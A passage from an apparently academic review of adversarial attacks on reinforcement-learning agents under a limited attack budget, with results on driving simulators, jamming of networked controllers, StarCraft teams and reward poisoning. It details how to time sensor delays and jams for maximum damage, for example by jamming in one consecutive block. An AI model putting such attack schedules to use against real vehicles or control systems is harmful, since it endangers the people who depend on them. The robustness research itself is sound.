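STA used 24 to 27 perturbations per episode, while the others used 29 to 30. STA's lead over the fourth adversary on SAC is within the margin of error for 250 test episodes, and it did clearly worse on DARRL. An agent that resists one kind of perturbation may therefore be vulnerable to another.

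The vision-language agent gives the clearest evidence about timing. STA delays only the agent's camera images, so the choice of sensor can't explain the difference between 62% and the 0% to 2% from random delays. The result comes from one such agent in one simulated town, and Xiong and Chang don't show which steps the adversary chose. With 30 perturbations for 50 steps, an adversary mostly has to decide which steps to leave undisturbed. It may have learned to delay many frames in a row, which a random schedule rarely does.

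The researchers also derive a bound that helps explain why timing matters for this kind of attack. The change in the agent's action is at most the agent's sensitivity multiplied by how much the sensor's reading changed during the delay. A delay has no effect if the scene hasn't changed, but it can have a large effect if the scene is changing quickly. The adversary's choice of moment therefore also determines the size of the perturbation.

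### Why timing is hard to learn

An adversary rewarded only for collisions gets no feedback from most episodes at first. When a collision does happen, the reward doesn't show which earlier decisions caused it, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm typically makes every decision in that episode more likely, including those that had nothing to do with the collision. These errors cancel out over many episodes, but until then they can obscure which decisions cause collisions.

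A tight cap on attacks makes this worse. Suppose an untrained adversary attacks on half the steps at random and can make four attacks per episode. If the best moment is step 20, the adversary will have an attack left in only 0.2% of episodes, so it rarely gets a chance to learn what an attack at that moment would do.

Many of these methods also end the episode early once the adversary has used its last attack, since its later decisions have no effect. *Less is More* ends the episode immediately, so the adversary gets no reward if the last attack causes a collision a few steps later. Xiong and Chang let the simulation run for some extra steps to catch such delayed collisions.

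Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, remove another source of noise in training. Their adversary picks a target action at every step, even when it decides to wait and the target has no effect. Ordinary training would still adjust these unused choices according to how the episode ended, so the researchers update the part of the policy that picks the target only on steps where the adversary attacks. Xiong and Chang do the same for the choice of sensor. In both cases, the timing policy still has to learn from every step.

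Another approach is to give the adversary examples. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) collects successful attacks by earlier adversaries and trains an "expert" policy to imitate them. It then penalizes a new adversary for deviating from the expert, and reduces the penalty as the adversary improves. The table gives collision rates in percent, with the standard deviation over five training runs, when the adversary can attack at most four times.

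| Driving agent | Left turn, no expert | Left turn, with expert | Merging, no expert | Merging, with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.7 ± 9.7 | 63.7 ± 10.3 | 82.5 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 3.1 |
| SAC | 72.3 ± 12.9 | 81.2 ± 3.9 | 69.8 ± 4.0 | 70.3 ± 2.5 |
| TD3 | 39.2 ± 22.9 | 80.5 ± 0.6 | 65.5 ± 3.3 | 56.0 ± 5.9 |

The expert helped most against the TD3 agent on the left turn, where training without it gave very different results from run to run. On the merge onto a main road, the expert made little difference against two agents and made the results worse against the third. That makes sense because the expert wasn't good at merges. With the same limits, it caused collisions against the PPO agent in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges.

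### Training only on the steps that matter

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) removes the unimportant steps from the training data. The adversary controls the other cars on the road to test a self-driving car's safety without waiting for rare crashes. American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so a test in ordinary traffic would need hundreds of millions of miles. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the general problem that the rarer an event is, the more data a system needs to learn about it.

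The 2023 method first estimates, for each state, the probability of a crash within a short time, such as one second. It discards the states where the estimated probability is zero and connects the remaining critical states as if each led directly to the next. The reward at the end of the episode then passes back only through the critical states.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary training, using the same learning algorithm for both, on a task where the adversary controls the eight cars nearest to the self-driving car. The adversary received a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The new method discarded 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps. The adversary trained on the remaining data learned to cause more crashes, while the one trained on all the data made no progress.

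According to the paper's theorem, if only 7 steps in 1,000 can affect the outcome, discarding the other 993, which add only noise, removes about 99.3% of the variance in the estimates that guide training. An adversary that trained on all the steps would need about 140 times as many episodes to get equally precise estimates.

The researchers then used the method to build a complete safety test. The other cars drive normally except at selected moments, when they make a dangerous maneuver with a learned probability. Feng, Yan and colleagues had already trained cars to choose such moments in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021). The test recovers the true crash rate by weighting each crash to correct for how much more likely the adversary made it.

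| Basic highway test | Ordinary traffic | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test drive | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Test drives needed for the same precision | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁴ |
| Crashes in that many drives | about 30 | about 290 |

Crashes became about 20,000 times more frequent, but the number of test drives needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100. The test needs more crashes because their weights differ, which makes each one less informative on average. The reported speedups across all experiments ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times.

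This method doesn't limit the number of dangerous maneuvers, so it doesn't show how to use a fixed budget. It also requires a way to recognize critical states before training starts. A later version, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), averages several value estimates and keeps every state where the average is above zero.

Either way, the adversary can learn only from the states that pass the filter. Filtering works well if the danger is visible shortly before a crash, as it often is in traffic. It would work less well for Haroon and colleagues' jammer, which needs some early attacks that do no immediately visible harm. A filter that looks only one second ahead could discard those steps.

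## When does a learned schedule do more damage than a simple one?

Most of the learned adversaries described so far were compared with weak alternatives, such as attacks at random steps. Research on radio jamming, where limited energy restricts the number of attacks, provides a harder test. For some systems, engineers have proved which schedule does the most damage, and that schedule is very simple.

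### Why a single block works so well

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2015; not the group that defined the SA-MDP), in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Scheduling With Energy Constraint*, studied a sensor that reports a machine's state to a remote estimator over a wireless channel. A jammer can block the channel a limited number of times and aims to maximize the estimator's average error. Its best schedule is to use all its jams in a row. Their companion paper, *Optimal DoS Attack Scheduling in Wireless Networked Control System*, proves the same result for a jammer that aims to worsen the performance of a controller that relies on the estimates.

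The reason is that errors accumulate over consecutive missing messages. When a message is missing, the controller predicts the current state from its last estimate. With each further missing message, the prediction carries the old error forward and adds new noise. Any gap in the jamming that lets one message through returns the error to zero.

In the companion paper's main example, the machine is unstable, and each missing message multiplies the squared error by 4 and adds 1. If every jam works, the squared error after one, two, three and four missing messages in a row is 1, 5, 21 and 85. Four consecutive jams therefore produce a total squared error of 112, compared with 12 for two separate blocks of two and 4 for four isolated jams.

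A jam may also fail, and then the message arrives and resets the error. The table shows the results of the paper's formula for a budget of 20 jams in this example.

| Schedule | Total expected squared error if 20% of jams succeed | If 35% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One block of 20 | 16.0 | 2,542 |
| Two blocks of 10 | 12.9 | 154 |
| 20 isolated jams | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Grouping matters much more in the last column because the expected error keeps growing as the block gets longer if more than 25% of jams succeed. At lower success rates, the error levels off. In the researchers' own simulations, evenly spaced jams left the controller's performance almost unchanged.

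The block can start at any time, because every message outside it arrives. If the channel also loses messages even without an attack, the best schedule is a single block in the middle of the run, as Li and Qin (2018) report in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Sequence with Energy Constraint Over Lossy Networks*. A block at the very start has no earlier errors to add to, and one at the very end leaves no time for its errors to persist.

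On a very unreliable channel, partly grouping the jams can do less damage than spacing them evenly. Li and Qin simulated a 40-step run with 18 jams, each of which raised the chance of losing a message to 70%. When the channel lost at least 55% of messages without jamming, nine jams at the start and nine at the end did less damage than 18 evenly spaced ones.

In all these results, the jammer fixes its schedule in advance. Gupta, Langbort and Başar (2010), in *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions*, let it see the machine's state at each step. The best jammer then follows a threshold rule, like the adversary in the recursion described earlier. According to a later paper by Gupta and colleagues, it jams if the state is above a threshold that depends on the time step and its earlier jams. Seeing the state lets the jammer take advantage of random disturbances,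 which it can't do with a fixed block.

### A learned jammer against two simple ones

Haroon and colleagues tested how much a learned schedule adds, using three simulated machines: a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. During a jam, the machine keeps following the last command it received.

Each machine had four fixed controllers. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller, which sent a command at every time step of 0.04 or 0.05 seconds. The other three, called A, B and C, had learned to send commands less often. Each decided how long to wait before its next command, up to eight steps.

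The researchers compared three jammers:

- **Periodic:** jams for four steps at every other decision, whatever the state.
- **Greedy:** predicts whether the frozen command would take the machine further from balance over the next step. If so, it jams for eight steps, the maximum.
- **Learned:** sees the same state as the greedy jammer and chooses a jam of zero to eight steps. The researchers trained it separately against each controller.

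The learned jammer crashed every machine in every episode, with every controller. The table shows the average jamming time in seconds for episodes that ended in a crash. Where a simple jammer often failed, the table also gives its crash rate as a percentage. The ± figures show the variation between three training runs.

| Machine and controller | Average time between commands | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
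|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 0.050 | 1.400 (3%) | 1.076 (87%) | 1.136 ± 0.068 |
| Pendulum, A | 0.276 | 1.548 | 1.044 | 1.064 ± 0.100 |
| Pendulum, B | 0.398 | 1.986 | 1.076 | 1.119 ± 0.050 |
| Pendulum, C | 0.382 | 2.572 | 1.048 | 1.130 ± 0.073 |
| Cart and pole, LQR | 0.040 | no crashes | 0.889 (95%) | 0.876 ± 0.033 |
| Cart and pole, A | 0.087 | 0.592 | 0.890 | 0.545 ± 0.188 |
| Cart and pole, B | 0.201 | 0.342 | 0.861 | 0.320 ± 0.000 |
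| Cart and pole, C | 0.316 | 0.606 | 0.906 | 0.396 ± 0.014 |
| Quadrotor, LQR | 0.040 | 1.994 | 2.074 (58%) | 0.755 ± 0.099 |
| Quadrotor, A | 0.108 | 0.602 | 1.558 | 1.068 ± 0.868 |
| Quadrotor, B | 0.206 | 0.637 | 1.846 | 1.237 ± 0.750 |
| Quadrotor, C | 0.257 | 0.920 | 1.830 | 0.654 ± 0.195 |

On the pendulum, the learned jammer used no less jamming time than the greedy one. A pendulum can fail only by falling over, and blocking every command until it falls takes the least jamming, which is almost exactly what the greedy jammer already does. The learned jammer was more reliable, however. It crashed the LQR controller in every episode, while the greedy jammer failed to do so in 13% of episodes.

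The cart and pole also has one main way to fail, and against LQR the learned jammer again learned to jam in a single block. It saved more time against the learned controllers, whose waiting times create opportunities to jam. In one episode with controller C, it waited for about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then jammed continuously until the pole fell at 0.56 seconds. The greedy jammer started at once and jammed for the full 0.64 seconds it took the pole to fall.

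The saving against controller B is less impressive than it looks, because the learned jammer beat the periodic one by 0.022 seconds, about half a time step, and this controller let the pole fall in 31% of episodes even without jamming.

The learned jammer's largest gain over greedy came on the quadrotor with LQR, where greedy needed 2.7 times as much jamming and still failed in 42% of episodes. The quadrotor crashes if it tilts too far or drifts too far sideways or vertically. Haroon and colleagues suggest that these three ways to crash make good timing more valuable. The learned jammer typically waited one step and split its jamming into 1.79 blocks on average, while greedy started immediately and jammed almost without a break.

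A second reason may be that a jam freezes the last command, so a short pause lets the jammer replace a fairly harmless frozen command with a more harmful one. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but removing two of the three limits and checking whether the advantage disappears could.

Against quadrotor controllers A and B, the periodic jammer was nearly twice as fast as the learned one. The researchers attribute this to its rhythm, which happened to match the times when these controllers sent commands. The learned jammer could also choose four-step bursts, so its training was probably at fault. Its reward added 1 whenever the quadrotor moved further from balance, even slightly, which encouraged constant jamming near the balance point. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

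The size of the adversary's reward for a crash also mattered. The researchers first considered 1,000, to match the controllers' penalty for crashing, but reduced it to 100 because the larger reward would have far outweighed the small difference in penalty between jamming all the time and jamming half the time. An adversary that gets too much reward for the final outcome may learn to cause failures without learning to save its budget.

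The learned jammer didn't need precise information. When retrained against quadrotor controller C with noisy observations, or with positions but no speeds, it still crashed the drone every time, using 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of jamming. Periodic jamming needed 0.92 seconds, and greedy jamming needed at least 1.75.

### What the theory leaves open

Haroon and colleagues also extended the argument for a single block to controllers that choose when to send commands. Let V measure how far a machine is from balance. Each jammed step can multiply V by at most a fixed factor, and V shrinks whenever a command gets through. On the pendulum, the factor is about 1.49, and V has to grow about 27-fold before a crash is possible. A crash therefore takes at least nine jammed steps, because eight can multiply V by at most about 24.

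This calculation uses a linear approximation of the machine and gives only a minimum. When the jamming came in one block from the start, it took 30 steps to crash the pendulum in 95% of episodes. Even 80 steps crashed the quadrotor in only 91%.

For a given number of jams, the upper limit on V is highest when the jams are consecutive. But a higher limit doesn't necessarily mean more damage, so the quadrotor result doesn't contradict the theory. The original proofs for linear systems are stronger because they compare expected damage directly.

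The simple 30-step block's 1.5 seconds on the pendulum can't be compared directly with the learned jammer's average of 1.136 seconds, because 1.5 seconds is the jamming time needed to crash 95% of episodes. The learned jammer needed 34 steps to reach 95% of its own crashes, slightly more than the block. On the cart and pole, the learned jammer needed 35 steps and the block needed 30. The learned jammer used clearly fewer steps than the block only on the quadrotor, where it needed 31.

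### When damages don't simply add up

An alternative to learning a schedule is to score every state for its sensitivity and spend the budget on the highest-scoring states. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, prove that this is optimal if the total effect is the sum of the separate effects, because replacing a state in the schedule with a more sensitive one outside it increases the sum without using more budget.

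They add that the result needn't hold for the long-run loss of reward. Interventions can change which states the agent reaches later, and the environment determines how an early error develops. The policy may also change during further training, and one intervention can alter the effect of another.

The jamming example shows how large that last effect can be. If 35% of jams succeed, every isolated jam adds the same expected error of 0.35, so ranking the jams separately gives no reason to prefer one schedule over another. Yet the total ranges from 7 to 2,542 depending on the schedule. Interactions can also make extra attacks worthless, as when one wrong turn of the wheel has already crashed a car.

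Zheng and Chen's own attack targets federated reinforcement learning, in which several computers train a shared policy and a server combines their updates. The attacker controls some of the computers and calculates harmful updates using states where the policy has no strong preference among actions, because small changes to the policy's parameters tend to alter its behavior most there. The preference-gap attack instead picks states where the agent strongly prefers one action. Which states are sensitive therefore depends on what the adversary can change.

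This rule was tested on the Lunar Lander game, with three versions of the game's dynamics and a server that filters out suspicious updates. The table shows how much return the trained policy lost.

| States used for the attack | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain (5.7% of states) | 148 | 137 | 371 | 219 |
| Random (7.2% of states) | 198 | 59 | 91 | 116 |

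Attacking the uncertain states did more damage on average than attacking random ones, even though the random attack used slightly more states. But the random attack did more damage on one of the three versions, and most of the difference in the averages comes from another. The experiment shows that the choice of states can matter a great deal, but three versions are too few to show that attacking uncertain states is reliably more damaging.

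In a pilot experiment on the same game, using every state reduced the return by 37, using a random 15% of states reduced it by 50, and using a random 5.7% reduced it by 92. Using the most uncertain 5.7% reduced it by 148. The attacker rescales each harmful update to the size of a normal one, so using more states doesn't make the update larger and may only make its direction less precise.

### Regular attacks on agents with a memory

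Clean observations can also undo earlier damage when the target is a learning agent. The agents in *ARB4WM* use their learned model to keep a running estimate of the current state. A false observation can corrupt this estimate, and the error can persist after the attack stops.

The table averages results for four such agents on four control tasks. The attack makes each altered image conflict with what the agent's model predicts. The highest possible score is 1, and the last column shows how much lower the score is under the attack than under random noise with the same schedule.

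| Frames perturbed | Share of frames | Score under attack | Score under random noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.553 | 0.890 | 0.337 |
| First half | 50% | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.190 |
| Second half | 50% | 0.804 | 0.931 | 0.127 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.784 | 0.918 | 0.134 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.015 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.005 |

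Perturbing every fourth frame does 0.015 damage, well below the 0.084 or so expected if it did a quarter of the damage of perturbing every frame. The researchers attribute this to the agent using the frequent clean frames to correct its estimate of the state, much as one delivered message resets the error in the jamming problem. The smaller number of perturbations could also account for part of the decline in damage. The benchmark can't rule this out because it didn't test a single block covering a quarter of the frames.

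Three of the schedules perturb half the frames, so they can be compared directly. A block in the first half does the most damage. A block in the second half does no more than perturbing every second frame, so grouping perturbations doesn't help if they come too late. An early error has more time to affect later decisions, and a late attack can't take away reward that the agent has already earned.

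### The conditions for learned timing to pay

A learned schedule can do more damage than the best fixed one only if the best time to disturb the agent varies between episodes and the adversary can observe something that reveals it. In the linear jamming problem with a reliable channel, all starting times are equally good, so the adversary has nothing to learn except to jam without a break. Random disturbances, several ways to fail and a controller with irregular timing all give the adversary more to react to.

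A greedy rule also reacts to the state, so that alone doesn't justify learning. Learning helps more when damage on the next step is a poor guide to later damage. The two are nearly the same on the pendulum, but on the quadrotor a jammer that looks only one step ahead often fails. The budget must also be small enough to force a choice, and training must find the better schedule. When training falls short, a simple rhythm can do more damage, as it does against quadrotor controllers A and B.

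To find out whether learning is responsible for an improvement, researchers need simple schedules that make the same number of perturbations, of the same kind. The number should match what the learned adversary actually uses, which is often below its cap. Random timing alone is too weak a comparison. In the jamming example with a 35% success rate, an adversary that learned only to jam without a break would do over 300 times as much damage as isolated jams, without ever looking at the state. Four comparisons would together give a clearer answer:

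- **Random steps** show whether the choice of moment matters at all.
- **A single block**, with its starting point chosen on separate test episodes, shows how much comes from grouping and position.
- **Regular bursts**, with the length and spacing tuned in the same way, show whether matching the target's rhythm is enough.
- **A schedule copied from another episode** of the learned adversary keeps its number and grouping of perturbations but breaks the link to the current state. Any remaining advantage of the original comes from reacting to what happens.

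Haroon and colleagues tested a block of jamming that starts immediately, but only one periodic rhythm. A tuned rhythm might have narrowed the learned jammer's lead on the quadrotor with LQR or controller C. They also measured jamming time only in episodes with a crash, so the periodic jammer's 1.400 seconds on the pendulum describes only the 3% of episodes in which it succeeded. Comparing crash rates at several fixed budgets would also count the episodes in which a jammer failed.

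## Does training against an adversary with a limited number of attacks make agents more robust?

In the published experiments, training against such an adversary usually makes agents more robust, but only one experiment tests whether the timing of the attacks contributes to the gain. Most of the evidence with an actual cap on the number of attacks comes from cooperative multi-agent learning, where several agents work as a team and the adversary takes over some of their actions.

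### An adversary that tracks its remaining attacks

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, define the setting as a "limited policy adversary Dec-POMDP". A Dec-POMDP is a decentralized POMDP: each agent acts on its own partial view, and the whole team shares one reward. The adversary observes the full state, the actions a that the team has just chosen, and the number k of attacks it has left. It can replace the team's actions with others, written â, as long as

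Σₜ Σᵢ 1(âₜⁱ ≠ aₜⁱ) ≤ K

where 1(·) equals 1 if the adversary changed agent i's action at step t, and 0 otherwise. Changing two agents' actions at the same step therefore uses two attacks.

The adversary's learned part chooses when to attack and which single agent to target. Its fixed part then makes that agent take the action with the lowest estimated value. The learned part's problem against a fixed team is an ordinary MDP with state (s, k), as in the exact recursion.

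The agents act on their own past observations and actions and don't see k, although the network that combines their value estimates during training receives it. In the 2012 model of Mannor and colleagues, by contrast, the agent learns of every deviation.

An adversary may learn to use all its attacks at the very beginning, because each attack tends to pay off. Yuan and colleagues discourage this with a penalty for straying from a reference policy that attacks with only a small probability δ. The best adversary under this penalty chooses each option with a probability proportional to

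p_ref(option) · exp(Q(option)/λ)

where p_ref is the option's probability under the reference policy, Q is its value to the adversary and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With five agents and δ = 0.05, for example, the reference probability is 0.01 for attacking any one agent and 0.95 for waiting. An attack on a particular agent becomes as likely as waiting only when its value is higher by λ · ln 95, or about 4.6λ. The penalty therefore acts much like a cost per perturbation, on top of the hard cap.

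### Evolving a population of adversaries

Yuan and colleagues' method, ROMANCE, keeps an archive of adversaries and updates it in rounds to stop the team of agents from overfitting to a single adversary.

1. Select several adversaries from the archive, favoring those that reduce the team's reward most.
2. Train them further against the current team, with a bonus for choosing different targets from one another in the same states.
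3. Add each new adversary to the archive if it differs enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise, keep one of the two at random. If the archive is full, delete the oldest member.
4. Train the team against adversaries from the archive, then start again.

In the tests, a trained team of 3 to 10 units fights scripted units in the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers trained the teams with QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperative agents, on six maps where the adversary had a budget of 4 to 8 attacks. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the six maps. RAP is a variant of RARL that trains several adversaries and draws one at random for each episode.

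| Team trained against | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| Random attacks | 96 | 76 | 53 |
| One learned adversary (RARL) | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| Several learned adversaries (RAP) | 94 | 80 | 70 |
| Evolved adversaries (ROMANCE) | 96 | 83 | 83 |

ROMANCE doesn't reduce the average win rate without attacks, while RARL lowers it by 8 points. The last column favors ROMANCE because its own method produced the test adversaries, though in separate runs. ROMANCE's lead is smaller under random attacks, which are a more neutral test. On two of the six maps, ROMANCE was significantly better than training on random attacks, and on one map it was significantly better than RAP.

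Teams trained against adversaries also behaved differently. On one map, the adversary drew a unit away from the group early in the battle. The ordinary team attacked without it and took heavy losses, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for the unit to return.

### Attacking the agents that help

ROMANCE's adversaries attack one agent at a time, so the rest of the team can learn to compensate. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that prevents this. It changes the action of one randomly chosen agent and then, over the next three steps, the actions of the agents most likely to help it.

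To find the helpers, the researchers calculate how a training update in response to the first attack would change every other agent's action values. They pick the agents whose preferences would change most.

A planner chooses when to start. It uses a transformer, a type of neural network that works on sequences, to predict the coming states and observations. From these it estimates D₀, the total drop in the team's estimated value if the attack started now, and D₁ to D₁₉, the drops if it started at each of the next 19 steps. The adversary starts now with probability

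exp(D₀/T) / Σₗ exp(Dₗ/T)

where the sum runs over all 20 possible starts and the temperature T controls how strongly the adversary favors the best moment. If all 20 drops are equal, the probability is 5%. If starting now would do 1 unit more damage than any other start, and the others are equal, the probability is 13% with T = 1, 28% with T = 0.5 and almost 100% with T = 0.1. Unlike the exact rule, this formula doesn't make the adversary more selective when few attacks remain.

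Lee and colleagues use the name WALL for training against this attack. They tested it on the same six maps. The table again gives average win rates in percent for teams that use QMIX.

| Team trained against | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved adversaries | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| One learned adversary (RARL) | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
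| Several learned adversaries (RAP) | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| Evolved adversaries (ROMANCE) | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL does better than ROMANCE even against evolved adversaries, the kind ROMANCE trains on. Against Wolfpack, ROMANCE teams win slightly less often than teams trained on random attacks. WALL's advantage also holds with two other learning algorithms. Its teams win 91.0% of games against Wolfpack with VDN and 92.6% with QPLEX.

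The two papers' results aren't directly comparable. Ordinary teams won 32% of games against evolved adversaries in the first paper and 70% in the second, on the same maps and with similar budgets. The second paper's teams may have been stronger, or its adversaries weaker.

The budgets within the second paper aren't fully equal either, because Lee and colleagues count the steps at which the adversary attacks, not the actions it changes. On a map with eight units on each team, one Wolfpack attack changes up to 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions in four steps, while an adversary that attacks one agent at a time changes only four.

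On the two smallest maps, Wolfpack attacks only one helper at a time, so it changes the same number of actions as the evolved adversaries. Neither attack was consistently stronger on these maps. The ordinary team's win rate was 31% against Wolfpack and 67% against evolved adversaries on one map, and 84% and 72% on the other. Wolfpack's largest advantages came on the maps with eight and ten units, where it changes far more actions than the other attacks.

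WALL's teams also train under heavier attack. On the eight-unit map, they face two Wolfpack attacks per episode, or up to 20 changed actions, while ROMANCE's published settings allow five. Part of WALL's lead may therefore come from more disturbance in training. Training ROMANCE with 20 attacks would test this, though a team may fail to learn at all if the budget is too large.

### Does the gain hold at other budgets?

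Yuan and colleagues trained teams against adversaries limited to eight attacks, on a map with five units per side, then tested them against evolved adversaries with different budgets. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Team trained against | 6 attacks | 8 attacks | 10 attacks | 12 attacks | 14 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59.2 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Random attacks | 69.3 | 48.3 | 25.5 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
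| One learned adversary (RARL) | 72.7 | 56.1 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.6 |
| Several learned adversaries (RAP) | 81.7 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 25.8 | 14.0 |
| Evolved adversaries (ROMANCE) | 89.9 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 48.6 | 41.5 |

The ROMANCE team wins about as often against 12 attacks as the team trained on random attacks does against eight. Its robustness therefore extends beyond its training budget, but its win rate halves between eight and 14 attacks. Every team trained with the same budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with 12 attacks would prepare a team better for 12.

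In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) tested transfer for a different kind of limit. Their agent uses in-context reinforcement learning, in which a transformer reads a record of its earlier actions and rewards and chooses better actions as the record grows, without any change to its weights.

In the main task, the agent makes 500 choices among five options, each with a different average reward between 0 and 1. The adversary falsifies the rewards the agent sees but not the rewards it earns. Two numbers limit the adversary:

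- **The fraction of steps poisoned, ε:** at each step, the adversary's false reward replaces the true one with probability ε. The researchers tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.
- **The poisoning budget, B:** the adversary adds a fixed amount to the reward of each option, and incurs a penalty if the square root of the sum of the squared amounts exceeds B.

With ε = 0.4 and B = 3, the adversary can make the best option look worse by 3 on 40% of steps, or by 1.2 on average, which is more than the range of true averages. But the steps it can poison are chosen at random, so this is a rate budget and the adversary can't learn when to attack.

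The researchers trained the agent at the same time as 200 adversaries, one for each task. The next table shows how a model trained with B = 1 did against adversaries with larger budgets, all with ε = 0.4. The figures show regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, so lower is better. Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm for this kind of task.

| Agent | B = 1 | B = 3 | B = 5 |
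|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained with B = 1 | 29.3 | 28.5 | 34.9 |
| Same model, no adversarial training | 35.0 | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 34.3 | 107.1 | 65.0 |

Tripling the budget made no difference to the adversarially trained model. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that such a model learns what rewards to expect from its tasks, so implausible false rewards have little effect. A model trained with B = 3 did somewhat better at that budget, with a regret of about 24.

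The B = 5 column is weaker evidence. A perfect adversary would never do less damage with a larger budget, yet Thompson sampling and the ordinary model both lost less at B = 5 than at B = 3. These adversaries had trained against the robust model, not the other two, and may not have finished learning.

The gain also depends on the attack. When the amounts added to the rewards were random instead of learned, the adversarially trained model did slightly worse than the ordinary one at all three budgets. Without any attack, its regret was 14.7, compared with 11.5 for the ordinary model. In a grid task with two goals, a model trained with B = 10 earned 267 without an attack, 13% less than the ordinary model's 307. Under an attack aimed at the ordinary model, the adversarially trained model still earned 267, while the ordinary model earned 144.

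### Adversaries that change course during an episode

The adversaries in these tests add the same amounts throughout an episode. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained an adaptive adversary, a second transformer that reads the history so far and can change its false rewards during the episode. The limits stayed at ε = 0.4 and B = 3.

Training on fixed attacks made the model robust to larger false rewards, but gave it little protection against false rewards that react to the agent. Its regret was 23 against a fixed attack but 88 against this adaptive adversary, where the ordinary model's regret was 98. Training against adaptive adversaries reduced the regret to 37, but raised it from 14 to 21 when there was no attack.

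Some disturbances change only gradually. Wind that blows hard from the northwest at one moment rarely blows hard from the southeast at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, represent this by adding a second limit to the usual size limit:

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

Here ε̄ limits how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next. The researchers usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε, so an adversary needs at least five steps to go from no perturbation to the largest one, and ten to go from the largest perturbation to its opposite. It has to prepare for a decisive moment, but it has no total budget to conserve, because it can perturb every step.

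The training method GRAD keeps a population of agents and another of adversaries. After each round, it evaluates every agent against every adversary and finds a mixture of agents and a mixture of adversaries that are in equilibrium. It then trains a new agent against the mixture of adversaries and a new adversary against the mixture of agents, and adds each to its population. RARL, by contrast, trains each side only against the latest version of the other.

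The experiments used five simulated robots. Under gradually changing attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest competing method's. One competing method was trained on the same kind of attack, but with ordinary alternating training, so the difference can't be due only to the type of attack used in training.

GRAD's advantage held against several other disturbances:

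- On a humanoid robot, GRAD did 17% better than its rivals when the adversary could change its push on the actions freely, and 40% better when the push had to change gradually.
- When random actions replaced up to 20% of the agent's own, GRAD did better than Tessler and colleagues' action-robust methods, although it hadn't trained on such replacements.
- With no attack, its returns were similar to those of the other methods.

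A tighter limit on change sometimes made the attack stronger. Against an agent trained with WocaR-RL, the adversary did the most damage at ε̄ = 0.02 and less as the limit was loosened. An adversary that always found the best attack would never do worse under a looser limit, so loosening it must have made good attacks harder to find. Liang and colleagues point out that a tighter limit leaves fewer perturbations to search through at each step.

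### Does learned timing improve the training?

The poisoning experiments and GRAD don't test this, because their adversaries don't have to choose when to act. In the StarCraft experiments, teams trained on random attacks did worse than ROMANCE teams against evolved adversaries, but both the timing and the target of those random attacks were random, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of target choice.

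In a test that comes closer, Yuan and colleagues removed the penalty that discourages early attacks, and the resulting adversaries did less damage. With the penalty, the attacks were more spread out over the episode. Using the budget better therefore seems to make the adversary stronger, but the researchers measured only the damage it did, not whether a team that trained against it became more robust.

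Lee and colleagues ran the only direct test. They replaced the planner with random starting steps and kept the total number of attacks and the method for choosing helpers the same. On the maps with eight and ten units, the randomly timed attack did less damage to ordinary teams. Teams that trained against it were also less robust than teams that trained against the planned attack. When they chose both the helpers and the starting steps at random, the trained teams were much less robust than those trained with the full method.

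This is evidence that timing matters in training, but the researchers chose these two maps because the differences between methods were largest there. They also tested every team against the planned Wolfpack attack, so teams trained with the planner had already faced attacks at similar moments. If those teams also did better against randomly timed attacks or evolved adversaries, that would show that the benefit goes beyond familiarity with the test.

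The same experiments suggest that an adversary should not always attack at the most damaging moment during training. Lee and colleagues varied the temperature T and found that intermediate values produced the most robust teams. When T was very low, the attacks came only at a few specific steps, and the teams coped less well with other attacks. When T was very high, the attacks came almost at random and often missed the important steps.

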